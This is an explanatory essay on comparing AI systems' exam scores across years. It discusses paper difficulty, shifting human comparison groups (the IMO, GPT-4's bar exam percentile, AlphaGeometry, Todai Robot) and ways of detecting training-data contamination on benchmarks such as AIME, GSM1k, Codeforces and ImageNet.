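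Combinatorics problems that require an unfamiliar idea have tended to be harder for AI than their difficulty for people would suggest. The snail problem was moderately hard for people, but no system that Burnham discussed in 2025 could solve it. A correction based on human difficulty would give too little credit to a system that faced several such problems and solved most of the other problems.

The mix of problems changes from year to year. Burnham found that eight of the ten IMO papers up to 2024 had at least one hard combinatorics problem, but only three had two that were at least as hard as the snail problem. The 2024 paper was one of those three, while the 2025 paper had one very hard combinatorics problem, the tiling problem at the end. For a system with AlphaProof's weaknesses, the 2025 paper was probably easier by more than the 5.6 points estimated from contestants' scores, and the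 1.4-point gain would be an overestimate. But Google's 2025 system was a language model with its own strengths and weaknesses, so we can't assume it shared AlphaProof's. A single problem is enough to erase the gain or multiply it several times.

The comparison between 2025 and 2026 is safer. In 2026 the weaker models lost points on the same three problems as strong contestants. *IMO 2026 Solution Notes* (Chen, 2026) shows that one of these, problem 6, was about whole numbers with common factors, not combinatorics. The models had no obvious advantage on it. Human scores are therefore reasonable evidence that the 2026 paper was harder for AI as well, so there is still a case for adjusting that year's rise upwards.

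## Is the human comparison group the same from year to year?

Even if a paper is equally hard for people and machines, ranking and equating can go wrong when one year's contestants are better than another's. In the simple model, let $F$ be the field's average ability, so that its mean score is $\mu = F - D$. Subtracting the change in the mean from the change in the AI score gives

$$\Delta S - \Delta\mu = (\Delta A - \Delta D) - (\Delta F - \Delta D) = \Delta A - \Delta F.$$

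Comparing the system with each year's contestants adjusts for how hard the paper was, but not for any improvement in the contestants themselves. The result is how much the system improved relative to them, which equals its real improvement only if they stayed equally good.

Suppose that two fields sit exactly the same paper a year apart, and that everyone in the second field is two points better. An AI system that hasn't changed scores 28 both times. If human scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, the results look like this:

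| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Field's mean score | 16 | 18 |
| Gold boundary (top twelfth) | 30 | 32 |
| AI system's score | 28 | 28 |
| AI system's percentile rank | 88 | 84 |
| AI system's score, equated to the first year | 28 | 26 |

Anyone who saw only the scores would conclude that the second paper was two points easier and that the system had got worse. If contestants improved by only half a point a year, nobody would notice from one paper to the next, but a comparison across ten years would be wrong by five points.

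### Who competes at the IMO

The International Mathematical Olympiad grew from 209 contestants from 38 countries in 1985 to 513 from 91 in 2005 and 630 from 110 in 2025, according to its *Timeline*. A twelfth of the field was 17 people in 1985 and 52 in 2025. If none of the extra contestants had been good enough for gold, the top twelfth in 2025 would have corresponded to the top quarter of the 1985 field. This is an extreme case, since some of the newer countries have strong teams, but it shows why a gold medal from the 1980s is not a safe benchmark for a system tested now.

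Team sizes have also changed. In 1981, 27 countries sent 185 contestants, about seven each. The next year, 30 countries sent 119, about four each. A country that can send only four students leaves its weaker ones at home, so the average contestant was probably better in 1982 than in 1981, even if no country had improved its training.

Growth in the field matters much less between recent years. The 2025 field had 21 more people than the 2024 field. If all 21 extra contestants scored below 35, removing them would lower the percentile rank of Google's 2025 score from 92.2 to 92.0 and its equivalent on the 2024 paper by only 0.13 points. For 2026, the International Mathematical Olympiad expected a record 685 contestants from a record 119 countries (*IMO 2026 to Welcome Record Participation*, 2026). The actual field was 666, which was 36 more than in 2025, so the top twelfth grew by three people.

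The individual contestants change much more from year to year than the numbers do. According to the Australian Maths Trust's *Australia's brightest young mathematicians compete on the world stage in Shanghai* (2026), four of the six Australians in 2026 were competing at their first IMO. If other teams are similar, the field stays at about the same level because each country's selection and training produce similar students every year, not because the same students return. One returning Australian won gold in 2025 and silver in 2026, but the student didn't necessarily get worse, because the share of contestants who won gold fell from 11.4% to 8.3%.

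### AI tools and Canada's take-home contest

AI could change the human comparison group by helping students prepare. In Proofs and Prompts' *What Does AI Do for Olympiad Students?* (2026), Beckett Bradford, a high-school student in New York, writes that AI has changed the way many students study but has not greatly improved their abilities, and that results in supervised contests are more or less unaffected. This is one student's impression, and contest scores can't easily confirm it, because a small improvement in contestants would look the same as a slightly easier paper. If AI tutors did make contestants better, adjustments based on human scores would understate the progress of AI systems.

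Cheating is a more obvious problem in contests that students take at home. Supervisors watch contestants at the IMO, but a student could use AI to cheat in a qualifying round and take a better student's place. That would weaken the field and make the paper look harder than it was.

Bradford gives the example of Canada's Repêchage, a second chance for students who had narrowly missed an invitation to the Canadian Mathematical Olympiad. Students had a week at home to solve about eight problems. According to Bradford, the 2026 cutoff was a perfect score for the first time, and the organisers ended the contest because of concerns about cheating.

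The organisers' figures contradict the claim about the cutoff. The Canadian Mathematical Society gives a minimum score of 81% for an invitation in 2026. The society did discontinue the contest that year, but it says this is because it will invite more students directly from an earlier round and wants to hold the olympiad before the spring break. It doesn't mention AI or cheating, though that doesn't rule them out as factors.

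Scores rose in the last year. The cutoff went from 71% to 81% and the median from 55% to 63%, although the share of entrants who earned an invitation also rose, from 25% to 29%. AI may have helped some entrants, but the problems may also have been easier or the entrants better. The pool had certainly changed, since *Math Contests in Decline?* (2026) reports that the contest that supplies the Repêchage's entrants lost 14% of its participants in 2025.

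### GPT-4 and the February candidates

The field of IMO contestants shows little sign of changing much from one year to the next. A badly chosen comparison group can distort a result much more than these yearly changes do, as happened with a well-known claim about GPT-4.

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it said the model had passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test-takers. The exam was the Uniform Bar Exam, which many American states use to license lawyers. Half of its 400 points come from 200 multiple-choice questions and half from essays and practical writing tasks. OpenAI reported a score of 298, with 158 points for multiple choice and 140 for writing.

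The bar exam's organisers don't publish percentiles, and OpenAI didn't say where its figure for GPT-4 came from. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, Martínez (2024) tried to trace it. Daniel Martin Katz's team, which had given GPT-4 the exam, had said in a footnote to an early draft that a chart from a recent sitting put the model near the 90th percentile. The best-known charts online came from Illinois, which had stopped publishing them in 2019. A score of 300 was at the 90th percentile on the February 2019 chart but only at the 70th on the July 2018 chart.

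The difference comes from who takes the exam in each month. Most law graduates first take it in July, and many who fail try again in February. In February 2021, 426 of the 710 candidates in Illinois were repeating the exam. The median score on the February chart was about 264, compared with 282 on the July chart. The score of 298 therefore beat a much larger share of the February group than of the July group.

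The ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile* reports that GPT-4 scored 297 on questions from July 2022. The February chart would therefore have been an especially odd choice for ranking that score. Nobody has shown that OpenAI used it, but it fits the claim much better than the July chart does.

Martínez read GPT-4's percentile among July candidates, the 68th, from the Illinois chart. Nationally, about 23% of July candidates are also repeating the exam, so Martínez next estimated GPT-4's position among first-time candidates. No chart existed for this group, so Martínez assumed that their scores followed a bell curve. Their published average on the multiple-choice half was 143.8. The organisers scale the written half to have about the same average, which gives an average total of about 287.6.

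The spread of first-timers' total scores wasn't public either, but it could be worked out from New York's pass rate. If $x$ is the pass mark, $\mu$ the average and $z$ the number of standard deviations from the average below which the failing share of a bell curve lies, then

$$\sigma = \frac{x - \mu}{z}.$$

Martínez's table of percentiles implies a standard deviation of about 35. With $\Phi$ for the share of a bell curve below a given point, GPT-4's position among first-timers is

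$$\Phi\left(\frac{298 - 287.6}{35}\right) \approx 0.62.$$

To compare GPT-4 with people who passed, Martínez removed everyone below 270, the most common pass mark. That is about 31% of first-timers, so GPT-4's position among the rest is

$$\frac{0.62 - 0.31}{1 - 0.31} \approx 0.45.$$

The paper's abstract gives this figure as the 48th percentile, but its results give the 45th, which agrees with the calculation. The table shows all the estimates.

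| Comparison group | Total | Multiple choice | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates, Illinois | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates, Illinois | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The July percentile suits a claim about test-takers. For a claim about lawyers, it makes more sense to compare GPT-4 with people who passed, but that standard is harsh, because someone who passes with exactly 270 still ranks at the bottom of that group. Candidates also have little reason to aim far above the pass mark, so their scores may not show how well they could have done.

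Martínez also reran the multiple-choice questions repeatedly, and GPT-4 got 75.6% correct, almost the same as the original 75.7%. But the result depended on the instructions. GPT-4 would have been at the 64th percentile of first-timers on this half when simply asked to answer the question, and at the 87th when given worked examples and more detailed instructions. That difference is about as large as the one between the February and July charts.

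The writing score is less certain. Katz and colleagues compared GPT-4's answers with good answers published by Maryland, but they had no official marking scheme and no training as bar examiners. If trained examiners had scored the writing nine points lower, it would have been at the 31st percentile of July candidates instead of the 48th.

The original researchers rejected Martínez's conclusion when an early version of the paper appeared in 2023, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*. Their main finding, that GPT-4 had passed, still holds, since it scored 28 points above the usual pass mark. Martínez maintained the criticism after the paper was published. Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests* quotes a talk in which Martínez said the most accurate comparison was with first-time candidates, or with people who passed if the aim was to compare GPT-4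 with actual lawyers. Alexander (2024) reported on the same event for the New York State Bar Association in *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive*.

The correction changed GPT-4's rank much more than it changed the case for rapid progress. OpenAI had put the previous model, GPT-3.5, at about the 10th percentile, and Martínez put it at the 2nd among first-time candidates. The improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was therefore about 60 percentile points instead of 80, which is still very large.

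### AlphaGeometry's average gold medallist

Some comparisons use a human benchmark that spans many years instead of a single year's contestants. Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, announced in January 2024, combined a language model with a program that makes logical deductions about diagrams. Its developers tested it on 30 geometry problems from IMOs since 2000. It solved 25, compared with 25.9 for an "average gold medallist".

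No such person sat the 30 problems. The figure combines the results of different gold medallists from many contests. If $p_j$ is the average fraction of problem $j$ that the gold medallists of its year solved, then the baseline is

$$B = \sum_{j=1}^{30} p_j = 25.9.$$

*Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists* (Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) gives corresponding figures of 22.9 for silver medallists, 19.3 for bronze medallists and 15.2 for all contestants.

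This method compares the people and the program on the same problems, and an unusual field in one year has little effect on an average over two decades. But the group of gold medallists changed from year to year. In 2000, 39 of 461 contestants won gold, and in 2021, 52 of 619 did. They also won gold partly because of their marks on these problems, so the average includes any good luck they had on the day. The same people would probably have done slightly worse on a fresh set of geometry problems. The average also doesn't show how many gold medallists solved fewer than 25, so we can't turn AlphaGeometry's result into a percentile rank.

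The human figures stayed the same in the 2024 re-run, but the results for older computer methods changed a lot. Wu's method, which dates from the 1970s, turns a geometry problem into polynomial equations and uses algebra to check whether the conclusion follows. AlphaGeometry's developers had reported that it solved ten of the 30 problems. Sinha and colleagues translated the problems by hand for a different program and found that Wu's method solved 15, even though the program couldn't express four of the 30. It took under five seconds for 14 of them on an ordinary laptop.

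Sinha and colleagues then ran Wu's method alongside an existing program that applies fixed geometrical rules and works out angles, ratios and distances. The pair solved 21 problems without any machine learning. They say that this rivals a silver medallist, though 21 is almost exactly halfway between the bronze and silver averages. Wu's method also solved two of the five problems that AlphaGeometry had missed, so combining it with AlphaGeometry brought the total to 27, above the gold average.

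AlphaGeometry solved 15 more problems than Wu's method in the figures its developers reported. The re-run cut that lead to ten, and the combination of older methods came within four problems of AlphaGeometry. Its own score and the human averages did not change, so its result was still as close to gold level, but much less of it depended on new AI.

The headline scores for the two versions of AlphaGeometry come from different problem sets, so they can't be compared directly. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (2025) reports that the new version solved 84% of all IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024. The first version solved 25 out of 30, or 83%, but those 30 problems suited its restricted language, and it solved only 54% of the full set. The human baseline also depends on the problem set. The old gold average of 25.9 out of 30 is 86%, so using it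 for the larger set would put the new version below gold level. The paper says that the new version surpassed an average gold medallist, and that claim requires an average worked out for the larger set.

### Todai Robot's deviation scores

Japan's Todai Robot project handled year-to-year changes in exam papers more carefully. The National Institute of Informatics started it in 2011 to find out whether AI could get into the University of Tokyo, known as Todai. Teams from universities and companies built separate programs for each subject, and the project tested the programs every year on mock entrance exams that large numbers of students also took.

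It reported deviation scores as well as raw scores. Japanese schools use these widely to compare results from different exams. If a candidate scores $x$ and that year's candidates have a mean of $\mu$ and a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the deviation score is

$$T = 50 + 10 \times \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

An average candidate gets a deviation score of 50, and someone one standard deviation above average gets 60. Scores on two papers are equivalent under linear equating if they have the same deviation score, so no further conversion is needed. Calculating a deviation score requires the standard deviation as well as the mean. In *The impact of A.I. on education*, Arai and Matsuzaki (2014) say they used mock exams because the organisers of the real exam published only average scores. In 2013, the AI system scored 387 out of 900 on a mock exam by the Yoyogi Seminar, a chain of preparatory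 schools. The students' average was 459.5, and the system's deviation score was 45.0.

For 2015 and 2016 the project used the June mock exam from another company, Benesse. The table gives some results from the National Institute of Informatics' *センター試験模試 6 科目で偏差値 50 以上* (2016).

| Subject (maximum) | Score 2015 | Mean 2015 | Deviation score 2015 | Score 2016 | Mean 2016 | Deviation score 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
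| English, written (200) | 80 | 86.0 | 48.4 | 95 | 92.9 | 50.5 |
| Second maths paper (100) | 77 | 42.8 | 65.8 | 59 | 46.5 | 55.5 |
| Physics (100) | 42 | 49.4 | 46.5 | 62 | 45.8 | 59.0 |
| World history (100) | 76 | 45.9 | 66.5 | 77 | 44.8 | 66.3 |
| Total, eight papers (950) | 511 | 416.4 | 57.8 | 525 | 437.8 | 57.1 |

The raw total rose by 14 points, but the average candidate's rose by 21.4, so the deviation score fell slightly. The figures imply standard deviations of about 121 and 123 points. On the 2015 paper, the 2016 total would have been worth

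$$416.4 + 121 \times \frac{57.1 - 50}{10} \approx 502,$$

or nine points less than the system had scored the year before. An announcement of raw scores alone would have suggested progress. The steady total also hid large changes in individual subjects, with a big improvement in physics and a big drop in maths.

Deviation scores still depend on who takes the exam. If the 2016 candidates were better than those of 2015, the system may not have become worse. The number of people who took the full set of eight papers was similar in both years, at about 116,000 in 2015 and 120,582 in 2016, but the number who took any part of the mock fell from about 440,000 to 264,604. We can't tell from the project's results whether the students who remained were equally good.

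Even within one year, the choice of group matters. The institute's summary compared the 2016 total with a national average of 454.8, the sum of the averages for the eight papers. The people who took all eight averaged 437.8, presumably because the higher figure included candidates who took only some of the papers. Using 454.8 as the mean, with the same standard deviation, would have lowered the deviation score from 57.1 to 55.7.

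Some reports of the result changed the comparison group again. *The Limits of AI*, an article on Nippon.com, says that a deviation score above 57 put the system in the top 20% of final-year students. If the scores followed a bell curve, 57.1 would be in the top 24% of those who took the mock exam, which not every final-year student takes.

The project's most impressive gain was measured against two different groups of students. Nagoya University and National Institute of Informatics (2016) announced that the program's deviation score on written maths for science applicants had risen from 44.3 to 76.2 in a year. The 2015 result came from a mock exam run by the Sundai schools with 8,162 maths candidates, and the 2016 result from one run by the Yoyogi Seminar with 1,168. But the program's raw score rose from 20 to 80 out of 120, while the students' average was about 31 on both papers. Even if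 the second group would have averaged ten marks less than the first on the same paper, that would explain only about five of the 32 deviation points gained. Most of the improvement must have been real, unless the questions suited the program unusually well.

In November 2016 the team gave up its goal of getting the system into the University of Tokyo. The Japan Times (2016) reported that the researchers had found a limit in the system's ability to understand some types of question. Later methods greatly improved its English. The National Institute of Informatics' *AI achieved a score of 185 on the English written exam* reports 185 out of 200 on the real 2019 exam and a deviation score of 64.1, compared with 50.5 on the 2016 mock. The raw score almost doubled, but the deviation score rose by only 13.6 points, and some of that rise could reflect differences between the students who take a mock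 in June and those who take the real exam.

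## Was the newer paper harder, or had the model seen the older one?

Competition problems and their solutions appear online soon after a contest, and developers train language models on text from the web. A model may therefore do well on an old paper partly because its training data contained the problems, or something close to them. Researchers call this contamination, and it is a problem for anyone who runs one model on two years' papers to find out which was harder. Contamination is not a serious worry for the IMO scores of 28, 35 and 42, because the problems were new when the systems attempted them.

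Suppose that a model solves 80% of the problems on last year's paper and 60% on this year's. Let $C$ be the points it gained on the old paper through contamination. In the simple model used earlier, its old score is $A - D_{\text{old}} + C$ and its new score is $A - D_{\text{new}}$, so

$$S_{\text{old}} - S_{\text{new}} = (D_{\text{new}} - D_{\text{old}}) + C.$$

The 20-point drop could come from a harder paper, from contamination, or from both. Running the same model more times measures the drop more precisely but does not reveal its cause.

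### AIME and HMMT scores against a human line

*MathArena* compared models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME and of HMMT, the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament, and used human results to estimate how much the difficulty differed between years. Both competitions ask for final answers instead of proofs. Each 2025 edition had 30 problems, and a model's score was its average over four attempts at each problem.

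The team plotted each model as a point, with its 2025 score on the horizontal axis and its 2024 score on the vertical axis. It then drew a line through pairs of scores, one from each year, that the same share of contestants scored below. For example, if 90% of contestants scored below 50% in 2025 and 90% scored below 55% in 2024, the line passes through the point (50, 55). For a model on the line, the 2024 paper was easier by exactly as much as it was for people. The team treated a point well above the line as a sign of contamination.

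This is equipercentile equating, with the line as the graph of the conversion function $e$. The height above the line is

$$\text{excess} = S_{2024} - e(S_{2025}).$$

A model that scored 70% in 2024 and 50% in 2025 would have dropped 20 points. In the example, the human results account for five of those points, which leaves an excess of 15.

On AIME, many models were above the line, often by 10 to 20 points. QwQ-Preview-32B was about 40 points above it, or 12 problems out of 30. The gaps were much smaller on HMMT. The team suggests this is because HMMT is less well known, so developers are less likely to have included it in their training data.

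The excess can be read as contamination only if the contestants were equally good in both years and the change in difficulty was the same for models as for people. An excess of 15 points is only four or five problems. If the 2024 AIME had a few more problems that suited language models, every model would be above the line without having seen any of them. Some of the excess could also be due to chance. The team gives a margin of error of 8.9 points for a model that scores 50% on one edition, so the margin for a difference between two editions is nearly 13. Many models showed an excess, but they all attempted the same problems, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

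The case of QwQ-Preview-32B is stronger. An error in the human line would shift the expected score of every model at the same level, so it can't explain why one model was so far above the rest.

The 2025 papers weren't completely new either. The team searched the web and found problems similar to eight on the 2025 AIME and one on the 2025 HMMT. The first AIME problem comes down to finding the number bases $b$ for which $b + 7$ divides $9b + 7$, and someone had already asked that on Quora. If the models benefited from such pages, the excess measures only the difference between two amounts of contamination:

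$$\text{excess} = C_{2024} - C_{2025}.$$

It would then understate contamination of the 2024 paper. The effect is probably small, because the team found that most of the eight were easier problems, which good models would have solved anyway. The effect also can't explain why the excess was larger on AIME than on HMMT, since a larger number of familiar problems on the 2025 AIME would have made the AIME excess smaller.

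It is harder to tell how many of the 2024 problems were online before that contest. If there were also about eight, this kind of familiarity would roughly cancel out. If there were many more, models would have had an advantage on the 2024 paper even if their developers had removed the paper itself from the training data. That advantage would not show that anyone had trained on the test.

### The harder photographs in the new ImageNet

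Researchers in image recognition faced the same question in 2019. For almost a decade they had compared their programs on the same set of images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Many feared that they had gradually tuned the programs to those images. Such tuning would inflate the old scores as contamination does, even though the programs had not trained on the test images.

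Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a new test set of 10,000 photographs by repeating the original process as closely as they could. They took candidates from the same website, Flickr, and from a similar period, and paid online workers to select those that matched a given label. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new set than on the original. The best program's score fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, a loss equal to about five years of progress.

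The newest programs lost slightly fewer points on the new photographs than older ones did. AlexNet, an early program, dropped 12.5 points, and the best one dropped 10.7. If tuning had inflated the old scores, the newest programs should have lost the most, since their designers had had the longest time to tune them. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were probably harder, though they couldn't rule out tuning that had helped every program equally.

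They also showed how a difference in difficulty could produce this pattern. Suppose a program has skill $s$, and the difficulties of the images follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Much as in item response theory, its accuracy is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{s - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + 1}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is again the share of a bell curve below a given point. If the new images are harder on average but equally varied, the number inside the brackets falls by the same amount for every program. It fell by 0.31 for AlexNet and by 0.36 for the best program, so one shift in difficulty roughly fits both.

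But the researchers had tried to make the new images equally hard. They recorded each photograph's selection frequency, the share of workers who said it matched the label, and then chose photographs with the same frequencies as ImageNet's. They also built two easier sets for comparison.

| How they chose the new photographs | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
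| Matched to ImageNet's frequencies | 73% | −11.8 |
| Frequency of at least 70% | 85% | −3.2 |
| Highest frequencies | 93% | +2.1 |

ImageNet's own photographs averaged 71%, so the matched set should have been slightly easier. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced its unexpected difficulty to noise in the measured frequencies, which affects the two sets differently. The frequencies were noisy because only about ten workers had judged each photograph.

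To see how, imagine that there are only two kinds of photograph. A worker selects a clear one 90% of the time and a doubtful one 50% of the time. Of ImageNet's photographs, which had already been through a selection, 80% are clear. Of the new candidates, only 20% are. Now take a photograph that eight out of ten workers selected. The chance of exactly eight selections is 19.4% for a clear photograph and 4.4% for a doubtful one. If the photograph comes from ImageNet, the probability that it is clear is

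$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.194}{0.8 \times 0.194 + 0.2 \times 0.044} \approx 0.95.$$

If it comes from the new candidates, the probability is

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.194}{0.2 \times 0.194 + 0.8 \times 0.044} \approx 0.52.$$

Eight of ten workers selected each photograph, so both have a measured frequency of 80%. But the true frequency of photographs with that score averages 88% in ImageNet and 71% among the new candidates, many of which got their eight selections by luck. Matching photographs by measured frequency therefore makes the new test harder. If 32 of 40 workers had selected each photograph, the measured frequency would still be 80%, but a new candidate would have a 99% chance of being clear, and the problem would almost disappear.

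Rechecking the same measurements can't reveal the mistake, because photographs that scored high by luck still have those scores. Engstrom and colleagues therefore asked 40 new workers about each photograph. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for ImageNet's photographs and 80.7% for the new ones, so the new set, which had seemed two points ahead, was more than four points behind. Adjusting for the new frequencies cut the average drop in accuracy from 11.7 points to 5.7. Correcting for the noise that remained even with 40 workers cut it to 3.6, plus or minus 1.5. About 70% of the drop had come from the way the researchers matched the photographs. The rest could be due to tuning or some other difference between the sets.

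The same thing could happen with olympiad problems. If someone matched old problems that Chen had rated 40 with new ones from a pool of mostly easier problems, many of the new problems rated 40 would be easier ones that had been rated too high. The new set would then be too easy, and a model that had memorised the old problems might score no lower on the new ones.

### GSM1k and its checks on difficulty

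In 2021 OpenAI released GSM8k, a set of about 8,500 word problems for schoolchildren that became a standard test of language models. To test whether models had learned its questions, Zhang, Da and colleagues at Scale AI paid people to write new problems without help from a language model and kept the resulting set, GSM1k, private (*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, 2024).

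Each writer saw three GSM8k problems and had to write a new one that took the same number of steps to solve. Other people then solved the new problems without seeing the answers, and the team threw out any problem where the answers differed. Language models make more mistakes with larger numbers, so the team also discarded problems until the answers were about as large as GSM8k's. This left 1,205 of the 2,108 problems.

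The team then checked the match in ways that didn't depend on how it had chosen the problems:

- People who saw four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%.
- People solved an average of 4.07 old problems in 15 minutes, and 4.36 new ones.
- Two models whose training data came from before 2021 did about equally well on both sets.

These checks are good but not precise. Only 14 people took the timed test, and the difference of 0.29 problems has a standard error of about 0.4, so the new set could be somewhat easier or somewhat harder. The old models were also weak at mathematics, so their scores are a poor way to detect a small difference.

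The models' results are more convincing than the checks. Some models' scores dropped by up to 8%, and nearly all versions of the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems. The leading models of the time hardly dropped, and Anthropic's Claude models did slightly better on the new set. A harder test should have lowered the scores of all models with similar ability, so difficulty can't easily explain why only some did worse.

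Contamination is also only a partial explanation. Models that were more likely to reproduce the text of GSM8k tended to drop more, but the correlation was only 0.36. Math-Shepherd dropped a lot but gave the text a fairly low probability. Its developers may have trained it on similar problems or on information about the solutions. The developers of the Llemma models reported that a few GSM8k problems were in the training data, yet these models showed almost no drop. Seeing a problem in training doesn't necessarily help a model, particularly if it could have solved the problem anyway.

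### Coding problems from before and after a cutoff

A model's training cutoff is the date its training data end. In March 2023 the programmer Horace He reported that, of the easiest problems on Codeforces, GPT-4 had solved ten out of ten from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones. Codeforces rated both sets as easy, so a difference in difficulty seemed unlikely.

Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023), in *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*, tested this on 8,116 Codeforces problems. They recorded each problem's difficulty rating, whether it was released before or after GPT-4's cutoff in September 2021, and how often its name appeared on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They then used a regression to estimate how difficulty and GitHub mentions affected the share of test cases that GPT-4's programs passed, with separate estimates for older and newer problems.

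Among the older problems, each one-unit increase in the logarithm of GitHub mentions raised the odds of passing a test case by 4.5% at the same difficulty rating. Among the newer ones, the estimated effect was 0.0%, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.4% to 1.4%. Harder problems would lower GPT-4's overall performance, but they would not obviously explain why the link with GitHub mentions disappeared at the cutoff.

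The explanation could still be wrong. Popular problems may differ from obscure ones in ways the ratings don't capture, and these differences may have changed over time. Roberts and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out such causes. GPT-4's pass rate was also lower on harder problems in both periods, so its results on the older problems did not come from memory alone.

This method fails when a model solves none of the newer problems. In the same study, GPT-4 solved no problems from after the cutoff on Project Euler, a site with mathematical problems that usually require a program. The regression therefore couldn't show whether GitHub mentions still mattered, and the newer problems might simply have been too hard.

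### Why a drop at the cutoff isn't enough

Many benchmarks now date each question so that researchers can compare a model's results before and after its training cutoff. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) showed that this comparison can suggest contamination where there is none. They studied forecasting, in which a model predicts events as of some past date and the outcomes may already be in its training data. They tested five leading models only on questions settled after the models' cutoffs, so the training data could not have included the answers. Four of the five still did better on the earlier questions, as a contaminated model would. A model's training data is more informative about the months just after its cutoff than about later ones, so its forecasts for those months can be better even if it has not seen the answers.

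They also proved that scores alone can't measure contamination. If a model solves 80% of the contest problems from before its training cutoff, contamination could have added anything from 0 to 80 percentage points. Adding more problems doesn't narrow this range, because the data don't include the score the model would have had on those problems without contamination. The proof also applies to a model whose scores don't drop on newer problems, since contamination may have raised its older scores by as much as harder problems lowered them.

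*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) tested three models on olympiad proofs. Gemini 2.5 Pro did 14.4% better on problems from before its cutoff than on later ones. All three models did better on older IMO problems, but on some other olympiads the pattern was mixed or reversed. Contamination can explain why a model does better on older problems but not why it does worse, so differences in difficulty must have affected at least some of these comparisons. Only 29 problems, a fifth of the total, were new to all three models.

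Whether scores drop on material from after a model's training cutoff also depends on how the questions are written. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) made two kinds of question from the same research papers. When models had to fill in missing words from a summary, they usually did worse on papers from after their cutoff. When they had to solve problems that another model had written from the papers, they did slightly better on the newer ones. Scores on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench showed a clear drop after the cutoff, but it disappeared when the problems were rewritten without changing their solutions. The models may have seen the original text in every case, so the lack of a drop doesn't prove that a test is free of material they saw in training.

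This weakens several reassuring results. In *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025), a system using Claude 3.7 Sonnet fixed a fairly stable share of software bugs from each quarter between early 2024 and early 2025. Dekoninck and colleagues report that models almost always do about equally well on editions of their tests from before and after the models' release. We would expect both results if there were no contamination, but neither rules it out.

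*InteractBench* (2026) found no sudden drop for six models on programming problems, but its method would have hidden one. For each year, it averaged a model's results over all problems from that year onwards. If a model solved 60% of problems from each year from 2020 to 2023 and 40% of those from 2024 and 2025, its average would be 53% starting from 2020, 50% from 2022, 47% from 2023 and 40% from 2024. The 20-point fall would look like a gradual decline, with no step larger than seven points.

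*AlgoBench* (2026) reports that GPT-4o solved 82.4% of programming problems from 2020 but only 63.8% of those from 2024. To control for difficulty, these scores can be compared with its scores on altered versions of the same problems. GPT-4o scored 38.2 points lower on the altered versions for 2020 and 23.1 points lower for 2024, so its score on altered problems fell from 44.2% to 40.7%. If the altered versions became harder at the same rate as the originals, difficulty explains only 3.5 points of the 18.6-point fall on the originals, and contamination may explain the other 15.1. The 38.2-point gap for 2020 would be a poor estimate of contamination, because the alterations could make a problem harder even for a model that had never seen the original.

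Contamination may also matter less for newer models. When *BenchChecker* (2026) removed contaminated tasks from a test of fixing software bugs, the scores changed by 42.5% for models from 2023 but only 5.2% for those from 2025. One reason may be that the newer models can solve most of the tasks whether or not they have seen them. If contamination raised the older models' scores more, the original scores understate how much AI improved between 2023 and 2025.

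### Two models and three papers

Zhang and Stadie describe two ways to measure contamination, one of which is to check for a sudden jump in errors exactly at the training cutoff. This method assumes that difficulty changes smoothly. It could work for the frequent contests on Codeforces, but not for yearly IMO papers.

The other method, difference-in-differences, suits yearly papers better. Its control is an unchanged model whose training ended before either paper came out, and it serves the same purpose as the common solvers that link papers in IRT. If the other model's score drops more than the control's between the older paper and the newer one, the extra drop is the estimate of contamination. A third paper, newer than both models, provides a check. The scores below are made up.

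| | 2024 paper | 2025 paper | 2026 paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control, trained on data up to 2023 | 50% | 42% | 46% |
| Newer model, trained on data up to 2024 | 80% | 60% | 64% |
| Difference (points) | 30 | 18 | 18 |

The control dropped by eight points from 2024 to 2025, which suggests that the 2025 paper was harder. The newer model dropped by 20, so contamination accounts for about 12 points of its drop. The 2026 results support this reading. The newer model led the control by 30 points on the 2024 paper, which it could have seen, and by 18 on the 2025 and 2026 papers, which neither model had seen.

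The two models should be close in ability. A control that scored 5% on the 2024 paper could drop by at most five points, however hard the next paper was, so nearly all of the newer model's drop would look like contamination. Converting the scores to log-odds, as the Rasch model does, helps when the mismatch is smaller. In the example, it raises the estimate only from 12 to 12.6 points.

With more models and papers, an analyst can put the same idea into the Rasch model by adding one term:

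$$\ln\frac{P_{ij}}{1 - P_{ij}} = \theta_i - b_j + \gamma E_{ij}.$$

Here $E_{ij}$ is 1 if problem $j$ was public before model $i$'s cutoff and 0 if not, and $\gamma$ is the average benefit of contamination. We can estimate a problem's difficulty from the results of models that could not have seen it, and then use the results of models that could have seen it to estimate how much they gained.

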